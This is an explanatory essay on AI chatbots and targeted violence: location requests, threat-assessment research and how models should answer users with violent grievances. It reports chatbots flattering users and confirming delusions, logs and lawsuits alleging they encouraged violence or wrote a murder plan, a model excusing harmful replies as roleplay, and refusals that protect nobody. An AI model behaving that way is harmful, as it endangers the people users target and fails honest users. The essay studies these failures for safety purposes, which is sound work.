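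It also doesn't support refusals that protect nobody. OpenAI lists refusing to give the mayor's office details and refusing to reformat the alumni directory as violations of its rules. A model should also tell someone how to remove her own address from brokers' sites, even though the reply will name sites that sell other people's addresses.

A model should usually leave those same site names out of its reply to someone trying to find a particular private person. A model that refuses to give an address but names the sites, as Gemini and ChatGPT did in Sherman's test, withholds very little. A court, agency or advocate can question the user or ask the target, whereas a broker rarely checks its buyers. The model doesn't need to save people an ordinary search, even though some will find the sites that way.

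How the model declines also matters. User studies cited in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that people generally prefer refusals that explain why and offer alternatives over bare denials. A model can say that it doesn't give out private addresses to anyone, then offer what help it can. This is more accurate and less insulting than hinting that the user is a stalker.

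Benchmarks need to measure both how often models help people who would misuse personal information and how often they refuse people with honest reasons for wanting it. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) scores models on how often they preserve privacy in questions about people, organisations and law. One of its example prompts asks how to use technology to gather private information from undergraduates without their knowledge. A model should refuse that request, but its refusal doesn't show how it would respond to an adoptee looking for a birth relative. A model that refused everything could do well on such prompts and still be useless to honest users.

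*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a better design for this purpose. In each scenario, the model has a tool for sending messages and gets two requests. One asks it to send someone private information about a third party, and the other asks it to send a non-confidential professional update. The model must refuse the first and complete the second, so it can't earn full marks by refusing everything. However, the requests involve passing on information rather than finding a person. A test of requests to find someone would need similar pairs, such as a mayor's office number and her home address, and would also need to score whether the alternatives the model offers work.

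### When the model can search and act

An agent needs to consider the purpose of the whole task before it starts searching, because by the time it decides whether to show the user an address, it may already have assembled a file on the target. Checking each step separately is not enough, because each one can look harmless, as with Chen and colleagues' agent. The agent should also reassess the whole task whenever the results reveal more, for example if a search for "an old colleague" turns up a court order protecting her from the user.

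OpenAI requires agents to work within a scope agreed with the user, which sets the sub-goals they may pursue and when they must stop to ask. Any sub-agents must follow the same limits. These rules mainly protect users from surprises. A stalker and his agent could agree on a clear scope, so the target still depends on the privacy rule for protection. OpenAI also tells agents to prefer actions that cause little disruption to people other than the user, which would count against messaging a woman's relatives to ask where she has gone.

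Agents can also monitor a person over time. A user might ask for an alert whenever a woman posts a photo or appears at a public event. Each post may be harmless on its own, but together the alerts could show where she goes and when. Anthropic and Google both prohibit monitoring people without their consent. A model should treat such a request as tracking, even if it would summarise any one of the posts.

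It would be risky for an agent to act as an intermediary by finding someone and delivering a letter to her, even without telling the user where she lives. The user might see the address in the agent's search history or delivery receipt, and the person being sought would learn from the letter that someone had found her. A human intermediary can ask whether she wants contact before passing anything on, and can stop if she seems afraid.

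Businesses may have information about their users that the model lacks. Suppose a company tells the model that everyone using its product is a licensed process server. That information is valuable if the company checks licences, ties every search to a court case and audits its staff. Using the earlier numbers, suppose this vetting reduced dangerous users from ten in 1,000 to one in 10,000. Withholding the address would then prevent only 50 points of harm per 1,000 requests, while honest users would lose about 1,000 points, so it would be better to give the address.

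Anyone with developer access to the model can claim to be a licensed tracing firm, and the model cannot check the licence. The provider therefore has to check the business before the model relies on its word. OpenAI may grant approved partners exceptions to some of its usage policies after reviewing the partner, the proposed use and the safeguards. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows tailored terms for some government customers. OpenAI's instructions to its models are stricter. They don't let any developer override the privacy rule, and they contain no exception for a vetted tracing firm. Even a well-run firm would need to watch for employees looking up an ex-partner.

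A business can also give a model information that no search engine has. A hotel's assistant may have a guest's room number, and a clinic's may have the time a nurse's shift ends. A caller who says he is the nurse's husband and wants to surprise her may be telling the truth. The assistant can offer to pass on a message but should not confirm that she is there.

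## How do threat assessors judge who is dangerous?

Threat assessors look mainly at what a person is doing, and treat what he says he will do as one piece of evidence among several. The practice grew out of efforts to protect public figures in the United States. It has since become the standard way for American colleges to try to prevent targeted violence, according to *Behavioral Threat Assessment and Management at Institutions of Higher Education* (Babij, 2026), a study by the research organisation RAND and the US Secret Service. Targeted violence is violence planned for a purpose, such as revenge on a former employer. Assessors depend on that planning because they have no signs to detect when a person lashes out without warning.

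### Making a threat and posing one

The psychologist Robert Fein and the Secret Service agent Bryan Vossekuil studied 83 people who, since 1949, had attacked a prominent American or approached one intending to attack. KUNC (2011) reported that the agency's leaders wanted to know more about such people after four little-publicised cases.

The 1999 paper challenged the common belief that assassins are either political fanatics or deranged. The attackers rarely had political motives, according to a finding quoted by the politics site Good Authority. Fewer than half showed symptoms of mental illness at the time, according to a passage quoted in Reason's *Just Your Typical Would-Be Assassin*. But in every case, the attack or near-attack followed an understandable and often visible process of thinking and action. An assessor can therefore ask whether someone is going through that process now, whatever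 their politics or diagnosis.

Threat assessors distinguish between making a threat and posing one. Suppose one man sends a senator forty threatening letters but never leaves his home town. Another man writes nothing, but he takes a day off work, travels to the city where the senator will speak, and walks around the hall the evening before. The second man probably poses a threat, even though he never made one. Few of the 83 people in the Secret Service study had sent their target a direct threat.

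Assessors often describe the move toward violence as a pathway. University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Warning Behaviors* (2016), a set of training slides, lists six stages: grievance, ideation, research and planning, preparation, breach, and attack. Suppose a man believes that his supervisor ruined his career (grievance) and starts to think of violence as an answer (ideation). He then learns the supervisor's routine (research and planning), gets a weapon (preparation), and finds a way past whatever protects the supervisor (breach). People can turn back at any stage before the attack. Assessors pay most attention to the change from thinking about violence to taking steps toward it.

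### Eight warning behaviours

In *The role of warning behaviors in threat assessment* (2012), the forensic psychologist J. Reid Meloy and colleagues proposed eight patterns of behaviour that suggest the risk of violence is rising. In *Warning Behaviors of Explicit Threateners* (2026), Almond, Zamany and colleagues asked 257 people who had threatened a person, group or organisation whether they had shown each pattern. Of these, 133 said they had later been violent.

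| Warning behaviour | Meaning | Share of the 133 who were later violent | Share of the 124 who were not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway | Researching, planning or preparing an attack | 68% | 19% |
| Fixation | Intense preoccupation with a person or cause | 67% | 31% |
| Identification | Seeing oneself as a warrior, or as like earlier attackers | 62% | 16% |
| Novel aggression | A first act of violence, unrelated to the planned attack, that tests one's ability to be violent | 62% | 15% |
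| Energy burst | More frequent or more varied activity related to the target | 65% | 17% |
| Leakage | Telling a third party of an intent to be violent | 61% | 14% |
| Last resort | Growing desperation that seems to leave no alternative to violence | 61% | 19% |
| Directly communicated threat | Telling the target of an intent to be violent | 83% | 73% |

Direct threats were about as common in both groups, but the other seven behaviours were at least twice as common among the people who became violent. Those people reported 5.3 of the eight behaviours on average, compared with 2.1 for the rest. When Almond and colleagues analysed the behaviours together, the best predictors of violence were pathway behaviour, an energy burst and novel aggression, each of which multiplied the odds of violence by roughly three or four.

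The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services notes that the activities in an energy burst can be fairly innocuous individually. A man who looks up his former manager once a month, then every day, and then starts driving past her office has done nothing illegal, but his activity is increasing. The department also notes that last resort behaviour often follows a loss, such as the end of a relationship or a job.

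The survey's figures are probably too clear-cut. Its participants were paid online workers recalling events from years before, and they reported both their warning behaviours and their violence in one questionnaire. "Violence" included shoving and spitting. Another 24 people reported actual or attempted homicide, which is surprisingly many for this kind of survey and raises doubts about how many answers were true. The researchers had already excluded 88 people for inconsistent answers about whom they had threatened. Direct threats were also bound to look uninformative, since everyone in the sample had made a threat of some kind.

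Comparisons that include real attackers support most of the list, but their results on leakage conflict. Meloy (2012) reported, from small samples, that school shooters in Germany were much more likely to show five of the behaviours (pathway, fixation, identification, novel aggression and last resort) than pupils who had only made threats. Almond and colleagues cite research on school shooters and terrorists that found no difference in leakage between attackers and comparison groups, but they also cite two other terrorism studies that linked leakage to violence.

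The eight behaviours are separate from a psychiatric diagnosis. At the trial of Anders Breivik, who carried out the attacks in Norway on July 22, 2011, forensic psychiatrists disagreed about his diagnosis. Meloy, Habermeyer and Guldimann (2015) point out in *The Warning Behaviors of Anders Breivik* that neither side's conclusions addressed the threat he had posed beforehand, and they instead reviewed his activities using the eight behaviours. They already knew what he had done, which makes warning signs much easier to see.

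### What attackers did before they attacked

*A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters* (Silver, Simons and Craun, 2018), published by the FBI, examined 63 people who carried out public shootings in the United States between 2000 and 2013. It relied almost entirely on police investigation files. The researchers started with 160 shootings and kept the planned ones whose files contained enough background, such as interviews with relatives.

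The researchers found no demographic profile that could have identified the 63 shooters in advance, although 59 were male. Fifty had an identifiable grievance, usually a personal one such as a rejection or a lost job. Ideology or hatred of a group accounted for less than 7% of the cases. Of the 34 whose planning time they could establish, 77% had planned for at least a week, so other people often had time to intervene.

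Thirty-five of the 63 shooters had revealed an intent to be violent (leakage), including seven of the eight who were under 18. One shooter had talked to a petrol station clerk about killing "a family". People had reported 26 of the shooters to police over worrying behaviour, but Silver and colleagues found no case in which a bystander reported the leakage itself.

A chat with an AI system can fit this definition of leakage, because Silver and colleagues counted private writing such as journals as well as remarks to other people. But 60 of the shooters had caused concern by something they said aloud, and only ten by something they did online. In 13 of the 15 cases where the shooter had a spouse or partner, that person noticed worrying behaviour. These attacks took place before chatbots were in wide use, and an attacker today may type more of his thoughts. Even so, a provider reading only text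 could miss much of what a spouse or colleague hears.

The FBI and Secret Service studies looked only at people who attacked or came close, so they can show how often attackers leak their intent but not how often people who leak it go on to attack. About half of the shooters in the FBI study were under financial strain, but so are millions of people who will never shoot anyone. Silver and colleagues warn against using their findings as a checklist or treating the behaviours as predictions.

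Comparing attackers with people who only made threats helps, but doesn't fully solve the problem. If a school counsellor talks a boy out of an attack, researchers will probably count him among those who never attacked. Meloy calls this the paradox of the field. Nobody can know which people would have become violent without an intervention, and it would be unethical to find out by leaving them alone.

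### When an explicit threat deserves more weight

A person who plans to attack a stranger, especially a well-protected one, has good reason to keep quiet, because a threat could bring police and extra security. This may explain why, in the research that Almond and colleagues summarise, terrorists who attacked had made fewer direct threats than other people of concern who did not attack.

Attackers who know their targets behave differently from other attackers. Of the 40 shooters in the FBI study who had a particular target, 22 had threatened or confronted that target beforehand, nearly always in person, and 18 had not. Silver and colleagues therefore caution against treating the absence of a threat as reassuring or its presence as conclusive.

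A threat from a woman's former partner deserves more weight than the same words from a stranger. He probably knows where she lives, when she leaves for work and who might take her in. He may have been violent to her before. He may also be using the threat to frighten her into coming back, whereas an assassin who made a threat would jeopardize his own plan. Jacquelyn Campbell and colleagues (2003) compared women killed by their partners in eleven American cities with abused women who had not been killed, a kind of comparison group that research on public attackers often lacks. Earlier threats with a weapon, the man's access to a gun, and separation were all associated with the killings.

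Suppose two men each tell a chatbot that they are going to kill a woman. One means a singer he has never met, and the other means his wife, who left him last week after he choked her. An assessor would want to know more about both men but would act faster on the husband's threat.

Neither man has made a direct threat in Meloy's sense, because the woman does not receive the message. If the statement is sincere, it is leakage. Evidence that direct threats reveal little is therefore a poor reason for a provider to ignore what users tell a chatbot about someone else.

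### Structured professional judgement

Most modern assessment tools leave the final decision to a person. In structured professional judgement, an assessor works through a list of factors drawn from research, marks each one as present, absent or unknown, and decides how much each matters in this case. The assessor also works out what might lead the person being assessed to become violent, towards whom and how soon. The assessor repeats the assessment when circumstances change.

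An actuarial tool assigns fixed points for factors such as age and past convictions, then converts the total into a level of risk using data from earlier groups of people. Two staff members with the same facts should get the same score. But planned attacks on particular people are rare and varied, so it is difficult to calibrate a score for them.

An assessor might want more freedom than a fixed score allows. A fixed score could give the same points to a farmer who has owned a shotgun for twenty years and a man who bought his first gun the day after losing his job, because both have access to a firearm. An assessor would be much more concerned about the recent purchase.

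Threat assessors use different tools for different settings. Almond and colleagues mention one for workplace violence, one for stalking and one for violence in general. The Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol, or TRAP-18, combines the eight warning behaviours with ten longer-term characteristics, such as a personal grievance or a mental disorder.

Trained people do not always agree when they use these tools. *Pioneering Artificial Intelligence Integration Into Forensic Risk Assessment* (Acklin, Topping and colleagues, 2025) cites two tests of agreement on the TRAP-18. In a 2015 study of terrorists in Europe, agreement averaged about 0.9, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. In a 2023 study that used a different statistic, agreement ranged from 0.20 to 0.63.

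Two assessors can also agree and both be wrong. The survey by Almond and colleagues gives a rough idea of how well a single sign predicts violence. Of the 114 people who reported pathway behaviour, 80% were later violent, compared with 29% of the 143 who did not report it. The sign would help an assessor decide whom to look at first, but its absence would be a poor reason to clear anyone. The sign would also be far less accurate among ordinary chatbot users, because their base rate of violence is much lower than the survey's 52%.

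Acklin and colleagues also tested whether an AI model could do some of the coding. They gave ChatGPT-4o a guide to the TRAP-18 and an anonymised case file of 2,850 words. The model matched two trained people on all eight warning behaviours in under two minutes, while the people needed 2.5 and 3 hours. On the ten longer-term characteristics, its agreement with them ranged from 0.23 to 0.62, and the two people's agreement with each other was only 0.58. The test used a single case. Meloy, a co-author, owns the TRAP-18 and earns money from it.

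The researchers told the model to mark a factor as absent if the evidence was unclear. That may be reasonable with a full case file, but it would be dangerous with a chat log. If a user never mentions a gun, the right entry for preparation is "unknown". Newer models may code a file better than ChatGPT-4o did, but they still can't code facts that are missing from it.

### Assessment leads to management

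Assessors are supposed to estimate the danger and also reduce it, which they call threat management. They can begin this work before anyone has committed a crime, when arrest is often impossible. Even when arrest is possible, it may only delay an attack if the person comes home angrier.

A threat assessment team usually includes people with mental health and police experience. The team might arrange treatment for the person it is assessing, help with debts, or ask a trusted relative to check on the person every day. It can also warn the target, change the locks at a workplace, or seek a court order that keeps the person away from the target or removes the person's guns. Nearly half of the shooters in the FBI study had considered or attempted suicide at some point before the attack, so helping a suicidal person may sometimes protect other people too.

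A setback can hasten an attack, so timing matters. Of the 50 shooters with an identifiable grievance, 22 had experienced a triggering event, such as a court ruling against them or the loss of a job. A team that knows the date of a hearing can arrange for someone to be with the person when he gets the result. An intervention can also become the trigger, for example if an employer has guards march him out of the building in front of his colleagues.

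Banning someone from a chatbot doesn't assess whether they are dangerous. An assessor with decades of experience told Mother Jones (2026) that people often get around account bans and carry on. The provider may then lose track of a user whose situation hasn't changed.

### An invented conversation, read as an assessor would

The invented case of the man who lost custody of his daughter shows how this works. The table adds some messages to the case and leaves out the chatbot's replies.

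| What he writes | What an assessor might see | What else it could mean, or what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| September: he asks how to appeal against the custody decision. | A grievance that he is pursuing lawfully. No warning behaviour. | Does he have a lawyer? |
| Early October: he asks about the judge's other cases and calls her corrupt. | Perhaps the beginning of fixation. | People who appeal often study a judge's rulings. |
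| Late October: he writes about her on five nights in one week and mentions that he has stopped going to work. | Stronger evidence of fixation, and possibly an energy burst. | He may be depressed and unable to sleep. |
| Early November: he writes that the courts will never put it right and that the judge ought to lose something too. | He now wants to punish her as well as win the appeal. Possible leakage, though it is vague. | He may mean that she should lose her job. |
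| The same evening: he asks what time the courthouse closes. | Possible pathway behaviour. | He may have papers to file. |
| A week later: he brings up a man who attacked a judge and writes that at least people listened to him. | Possible identification. | Is this one bitter remark, or has he been reading about attackers for weeks? |
| The next day: he complains that his brother is worried and has taken away his rifle. | He recently had a weapon, and someone who knows him well was alarmed enough to act. | Does he have another gun? What did the brother see? |
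| Two days later: he writes that the appeal has failed and that there is only one thing left to do. | Possible last resort behaviour after a triggering event. | He may be thinking of suicide, or of going to a newspaper. |

By the end, the man may have shown six of the eight warning behaviours. He has shown no sign of novel aggression and has never threatened the judge directly. Software that searched for explicit threats one message at a time could miss him.

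An assessor would want someone to find out more that day, because the signs have accumulated, the man recently had a rifle, and he has just lost what may have been his last hope of a lawful remedy. The assessor would worry about the man's safety as well as the judge's, but would not conclude that he is going to attack the judge. Nearly every line has an innocent explanation, and some of those explanations are probably correct.

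If he had written in his last message that the appeal had failed but that he would see his daughter on Saturday and had found a new lawyer, the earlier messages would still deserve attention. They would be less urgent, because he would have something to lose and another way forward.

### What the assessor needs and the provider lacks

The assessor would probably start with the brother. He may know whether there are other guns, whether the man has ever hurt anyone, and whether he has talked like this after earlier disappointments. The man's former wife might describe violence that never reached the police. Court staff could check whether he has sent letters or been seen waiting near the judge's car.

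Almond and colleagues recommend interviewing the person where possible, talking to people who see him often, and checking police reports and public information. An interviewer can ask what he meant by a remark like "one thing left to do" and see how he reacts. Assessors also look for protective factors, which make violence less likely, such as a job he wants to keep, a friend who visits or treatment that is helping. People rarely mention these when they complain to a chatbot, so a transcript may make someone look more dangerous than he is.

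A transcript can also make someone look safer than they are, because it may leave out their history. Mother Jones reported that the Tumbler Ridge attacker had been hospitalized involuntarily, and that police had once taken guns from the family home and later returned them. Local authorities had that history, while OpenAI had the account it had banned. Threat assessment teams exist to combine such information.

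Chat logs contain evidence that assessors have rarely had. They can give a dated, private record of how someone's thinking changed over months, including things he would not tell his family. Other people can see and report a worrying post on social media, but usually only the provider can see a chat.

### What assessors have found in chatbot cases

Mother Jones interviewed five leading threat assessors in the United States and Canada for its April 2026 article. One with psychiatric expertise described about half a dozen recent cases involving chatbots, most about possible workplace violence. He said getting technical information made insecure people feel powerful, and that chatbots could be very good at reinforcing a delusion.

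Andrea Ringrose, an assessor in Vancouver, calls the pattern "facilitated fixation". A vulnerable person looks for confirmation of how he feels, and the chatbot provides it, along with practical help with a plan. One conversation can strengthen his grievance and also move him along the pathway into research and planning. Assessors interviewed for a second Mother Jones (2026) article, from May, similarly said that a troubled person can move from violent thoughts towards action much more easily with a chatbot than through ordinary internet use.

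The assessors' accounts are a reason to take the idea seriously, but they are weak evidence of how often it happens. Most of the assessors were anonymous and described confidential investigations that outsiders can't check. In the half-dozen cases, investigators found the chats only after they had begun looking into the person for other reasons. Nobody compared these people with users who had similar conversations and harmed no one. One assessor also cautioned that individual cases don't prove that chatbots alone can cause violence, since attackers usually have several motives and influences.

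If Ringrose is right, an assessor needs to read the chatbot's replies as well as the user's messages. In the custody case, it would matter a great deal whether the chatbot had agreed for two months that the judge was corrupt or had kept steering the conversation back to the man's appeal and his daughter.

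## How should a model respond when a grievance turns towards violence?

By November, the man in the custody case would have read dozens of chatbot replies about the judge, possibly before anyone at the provider had looked at his chats. Those replies might have calmed him, made no difference, or helped convince him that she deserved to suffer.

### Agreement that feeds a grievance

Chatbots tend to agree with their users and flatter them, which researchers call sycophancy. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of replies, and people often like a reply that takes their side. Usually this does little harm, but a man who believes a judge is persecuting him may take a chatbot's agreement as confirmation from a well-informed outsider.

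A model can do harm long before a user mentions violence. If a father writes that the judge in his custody case hates fathers, the model can say that losing custody must be devastating, which is almost certainly true. If it says that the ruling sounds biased, it is guessing from one side of the story. He may then ask why the judge would do this to him. If the model suggests that she was protecting a friend, it gives him an explanation he may never have considered, and a few weeks later he may treat it as a fact.

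A murder-suicide in Greenwich, Connecticut, is a well-known example of how a grievance might lead to violence. Fortune (2025) reported that, according to police, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Carrier Management (2025) reported that he had talked to ChatGPT for months about his fear that people were watching him and trying to kill him.

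ChatGPT's role in the deaths is an allegation. Adams's estate is suing OpenAI, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Sued After Family Claims ChatGPT 'Enabled' Murder-Suicide in US Case* quotes the estate's claim that the chatbot "validated and magnified each new paranoid belief" and recast the people closest to Soelberg, especially his mother, as adversaries. Soelberg's estate has also sued, and its lawyers argue in Hagens Berman's *Lawsuit Filed Against OpenAI Following Murder-Suicide in Connecticut* that ChatGPT intensified his crisis and failed to guide him towards professional help. Soelberg had earlier been arrested more than once in Greenwich, according to Greenwich Free Press' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Intensified Old Greenwich Man's Delusions*. The deaths alone can't show whether the chats caused his beliefs, worsened them or mostly recorded them.

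In a federal indictment announced in December 2025, prosecutors alleged that Brett Dadig, a Pittsburgh man, had stalked and threatened more than ten women in several states, and that he called ChatGPT his therapist and best friend. The chatbot allegedly told him that "haters" were good for his podcast and encouraged him to keep looking for a wife in places such as gyms. Some of this seems to come from Dadig's own descriptions of the chats. Advice to keep podcasting or go to the gym would be harmless for most users, but if the allegations are true, ChatGPT was encouraging a man to carry on when women were trying to avoid him.

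In another lawsuit, described in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, the chatbot allegedly fuelled a North Carolina woman's false belief that her husband was abusive, then wrote a "personalized plan" for killing him. Many women who tell a chatbot that their husband is abusive are right, so a model can't avoid this by rejecting such accusations and has to help without deciding whether they are true.

### Sympathy without agreement

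In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of a user's distress from the effect of a delusion, a fixed belief that survives evidence against it. A language model played 30 fictional users, based on 40 documented cases, in 4,200 conversations with six chatbots. Each user had two versions with the same level of distress, but only one had a delusion, such as a belief in a divine mission. In the last four of each conversation's 16 turns, the user talked about suicide, self-harm or hurting other people.

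The weaker chatbots detected the user's distress but often failed to act on it. When asked to rate the distress, they rated it about equally high in the versions with and without a delusion. Yet OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, suggested professional or social support in 37% of the final turns without a delusion and only 8% of those with one.

Accepting the user's beliefs appears to explain more of this gap than sympathy does. In the delusional conversations, chatbots that had gone many turns without challenging the user's premises were less likely to suggest help. In the ordinary conversations, chatbots that had gone similarly long without a challenge were slightly more likely to suggest it. Chatbots that gave emotional support suggested help less often in both versions, by about the same amount. These are correlations, so they don't prove that early agreement made chatbots less likely to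 suggest help later.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5% of turns, while the four open models did so in 41% to 61%. The study left out delusions of persecution, which matter most for someone who thinks a judge or his mother is plotting against him. It also combined harm to others with suicide and self-harm, so it doesn't report a separate result for violence against others.

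### What chatbots did when real users mentioned violence

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) studied the chats of 19 people whose use of a chatbot had reportedly harmed them psychologically. The logs contained 391,562 messages, mostly from conversations with GPT-4o. Users expressed violent thoughts about other people in 82 of these messages. The chatbots acknowledged the feelings behind these thoughts about 60% of the time but discouraged violence only 17% of the time.

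The chatbots encouraged the violent thoughts in a third of cases, according to the paper's introduction and chart. The results text gives 17%, perhaps because someone confused the figure with the share of replies that discouraged violence. One user wanted to kill people at an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back, then take revenge with her beside him if he still wanted to.

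These logs came from people who were already in trouble, so they can't show how often chatbots encourage violence among users in general. But they show that some chatbots did encourage it, in private and in response to explicit statements.

In *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), some of the same researchers then tested newer models on excerpts from 18 of these users' chats. They gave each model a conversation up to one of the user's messages, had it write the next reply, and used another model to score that reply. The table shows some of the results for violence.

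| Model | Replies that discouraged violence | Replies that facilitated violence |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots in the original chats | 19% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 7% | 9% |
| Grok 4.20 | 21% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16% | 6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51% | 0.7% |

The right-hand column is easier to interpret, because a model should never facilitate violence. But a reply that doesn't discourage violence may be fine, since the test scored replies to every user message in an excerpt and some messages may have been about something else. The two columns come from different sets of excerpts, each drawn from only four users, so a model's score may depend heavily on how it handled one or two of them. All the companies in the table have since released newer models.

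GPT-5.4 became less likely to discourage violence when the researchers included more of the earlier conversation before the excerpt. They give exact figures for self-harm, which the model failed to discourage 30% of the time at first and 41% of the time after 350 extra messages. Across both kinds of harm, 100 extra messages made the model discourage harm less often, by about four percentage points, but had no clear effect on how often it facilitated harm. In long chats, then, the model seems to object less often without helping more often. A man who has written about the same judge every night for two months could still take the lack of objection as agreement.

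Models can also excuse a harmful reply by treating the conversation as fiction. Moore and colleagues found that a large Qwen model, in its written reasoning, often justified its replies by calling the conversation creative writing, metaphor or roleplay. The users had experienced delusions, so many of them probably meant what they wrote. A model that makes the same mistake about a plan to hurt a real judge may help improve the plan.

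### What a good reply contains

Suppose the man in the custody case writes that his appeal has failed and that there is only one thing left to do. A good reply might be:

"I'm sorry. You put months into that appeal, and losing it must be awful. When you say there's one thing left to do, are you thinking about killing yourself, or about hurting the judge? I won't help with either, but I want to help you get through tonight. If you hurt her, your daughter could lose you as well. Could your brother come over now?"

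The model should add a crisis line, and tell him to call emergency services if he might act soon.

The reply accepts that he is in pain but leaves open whether the judge treated him unfairly. Aquilina and colleagues call this "non-collusive empathy", a principle from the clinical care of people with psychosis. A clinician acknowledges what the patient is going through, avoids endorsing the delusion, and steers the conversation towards coping, safety and professional support. Under the same guidance, clinicians avoid blunt confrontation because it can make a patient defensive and damage trust. The model therefore shouldn't insist that the judge was fair, which it doesn't know either. It can say that it has only heard his side and that there are lawful ways to complain about a judge.

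A model can be cautious without dismissing users' feelings. In Aquilina and colleagues' simulations, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 were about equally safe, but GPT-5.5 was less dismissive, scoring 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.71 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

When the model asks about intent, it should name the possible harm. A man who plans to hurt someone else can truthfully say yes if the model only asks whether he is safe. Moore and colleagues cite clinical research suggesting that patients can benefit from talking about thoughts of suicide or of harming others, though they warn that chatbots may struggle to discuss these thoughts sensitively enough. Asking is compatible with OpenAI's rule against asking about intent to decide whether to refuse, because the model will withhold dangerous help whatever he answers. The model also shouldn't promise to keep his answer private.

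The model should withhold anything that would help him reach the judge or get a weapon, such as where she parks or how to replace the rifle his brother took. It is harder to decide whether to tell him when the courthouse closes, because the hours are public and he may have papers to file. Withholding them protects the judge very little, but the model can instead explain how to file online or through the court clerk, which meets any real need to file without helping him time a visit.

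Many models have been poor at warning users about the consequences. *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested models with requests for help with crimes taken from Chinese and American court cases. On the American cases, Llama-3.1-8B avoided giving illegal help 85% of the time but offered a warning or guidance only 1% of the time, compared with 24% for GPT-4o. These models are now old, and those in the study gave less help with severe violent crimes than with common minor ones. Still, the results show that a model can refuse reliably while telling the user almost nothing useful.

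A warning about prison may also have little effect on someone who expects to die. The man's daughter may matter more to him, but the model should mention her gently, since he could easily hear it as blame.

When a model suggests someone to talk to, it should be someone the user still trusts. His brother is a good choice because he has already noticed the danger and acted. Suggesting that Soelberg talk to his mother could have been disastrous if he already saw her as an enemy. A model should therefore check what the user has said about a person before suggesting them.

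| Part of the reply | Support from work with people | What chatbot studies have tested |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge the feeling without endorsing the accusation | Clinical guidance on psychosis recommends it | Accepting delusions went with fewer suggestions of help in simulations |
| Ask directly about intent | Clinical research suggests that talking about such thoughts can help | Apparently nothing on violence |
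| Withhold means and whereabouts | Good evidence that limiting access to lethal means prevents suicides; less for planned attacks | Whether models withhold help, but not whether this prevents harm |
| Name the consequences | Mostly common sense | How often models give warnings, but not whether users listen |
| Offer people who can help | Standard in crisis care and threat management | How often models suggest help, but not whether users accept it |

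The main weakness in the evidence, as the right-hand column shows, is that researchers have measured what models write but not what users do next. The judge's safety depends on what the man does. A crisis counsellor can hear his voice, wait through a silence and send someone to his door, so a method that works for a counsellor may work less well in text from a model.

Developers can at least change what models write. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that training with advice from more than 170 mental health experts reduced replies that fell short of OpenAI's standards by 65% to 80%.

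Adding instructions to an existing model is less reliable. Aquilina and colleagues found that open models were less likely to confirm delusions when told to check for a delusion and then plan a response, but not when told to assess the user's distress before replying. The check was often wrong, though. One model missed 80% of the delusional messages, and another flagged delusions in 62% of the messages that had none.

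### Carrying warning signs between chats

If the man opens a new chat and asks only what time the courthouse closes, a model without access to his earlier chats has no sign of danger to act on. In May 2026, OpenAI introduced safety summaries, which are notes that carry signs of danger from earlier chats into later ones. ChatGPT uses these notes only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. They cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and are separate from the memory ChatGPT uses to personalise its replies. Mental health experts advised OpenAI on when to create a note and how long to use it.

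The gains OpenAI reported in handling harm to others (16% in long single chats, and 52% across several chats on GPT-5.5 Instant) are hard to interpret without the starting rates. If OpenAI meant a relative increase, a 52% improvement could take safe replies from 20% to about 30%, or from 60% to about 91%. If it meant percentage points, the safe rate could have gone from 30% to 82%. A user like the man in the custody case would be much more likely to get an unsafe reply if the final rate were 30% than if it were 82% or 91%.

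OpenAI also scored the notes themselves in more than 4,000 evaluations. They averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. OpenAI did not explain what kinds of mistake lowered the accuracy score. A slightly wrong date might not matter, but recording a line from a user's short story as a real threat would. In ordinary chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the notes.

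The wording of a note could matter a great deal. In Aquilina and colleagues' simulations, open models that summarised the conversation before replying became less likely to suggest help. The researchers think the summaries may have repeated the delusion to the model. OpenAI's notes are narrower, and the company found a benefit in its own tests. But a note that reads "the judge is corrupt" would pass on the man's accusation as fact. "The user believes the judge is corrupt and has written that she should lose something" would convey the warning sign without endorsing the accusation.

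A note can also make a model suspicious for too long. Suppose a woman writes one evening that she could murder her boss, then asks the next week for help with his leaving card. If the model responds with a crisis line, it has misread her, and she may stop telling it when she is upset. Automated labelling can easily produce this kind of mistake. In Moore and colleagues' chat-log study, a model labelled 133 messages as violent thoughts, but the researchers rejected 51 of those labels after reading the messages.

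After one angry remark, a model should therefore be careful only about requests that could endanger the person the user named, and only for a short time. Repeated remarks, or steps towards an attack, justify more caution. The model should also take good news into account. If the man in the custody case finds a new lawyer and starts seeing his daughter again, the note should include that or expire.

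### Ending the chat or keeping the user talking

OpenAI announced on October 30, 2026 that ChatGPT will be able to end chats that fixate on violence. ChatGPT will also be more cautious about sharing information that someone could misuse when recent chats show warning signs. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not define these warning signs or say how many chats it had ended or accounts it had paused. OpenAI plans to publish its first report on this work in early 2027.

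Ending a chat makes most sense when the conversation is strengthening the user's fixation. A man who spends three hours a night imagining his revenge in a chat is rehearsing it in front of an audience, even if every reply is disapproving. The DelusionEval results also suggest that a model may object less as a chat gets longer, so a new chat with an accurate safety summary might be safer than the 400th message of an old one. OpenAI has not published a test of this.

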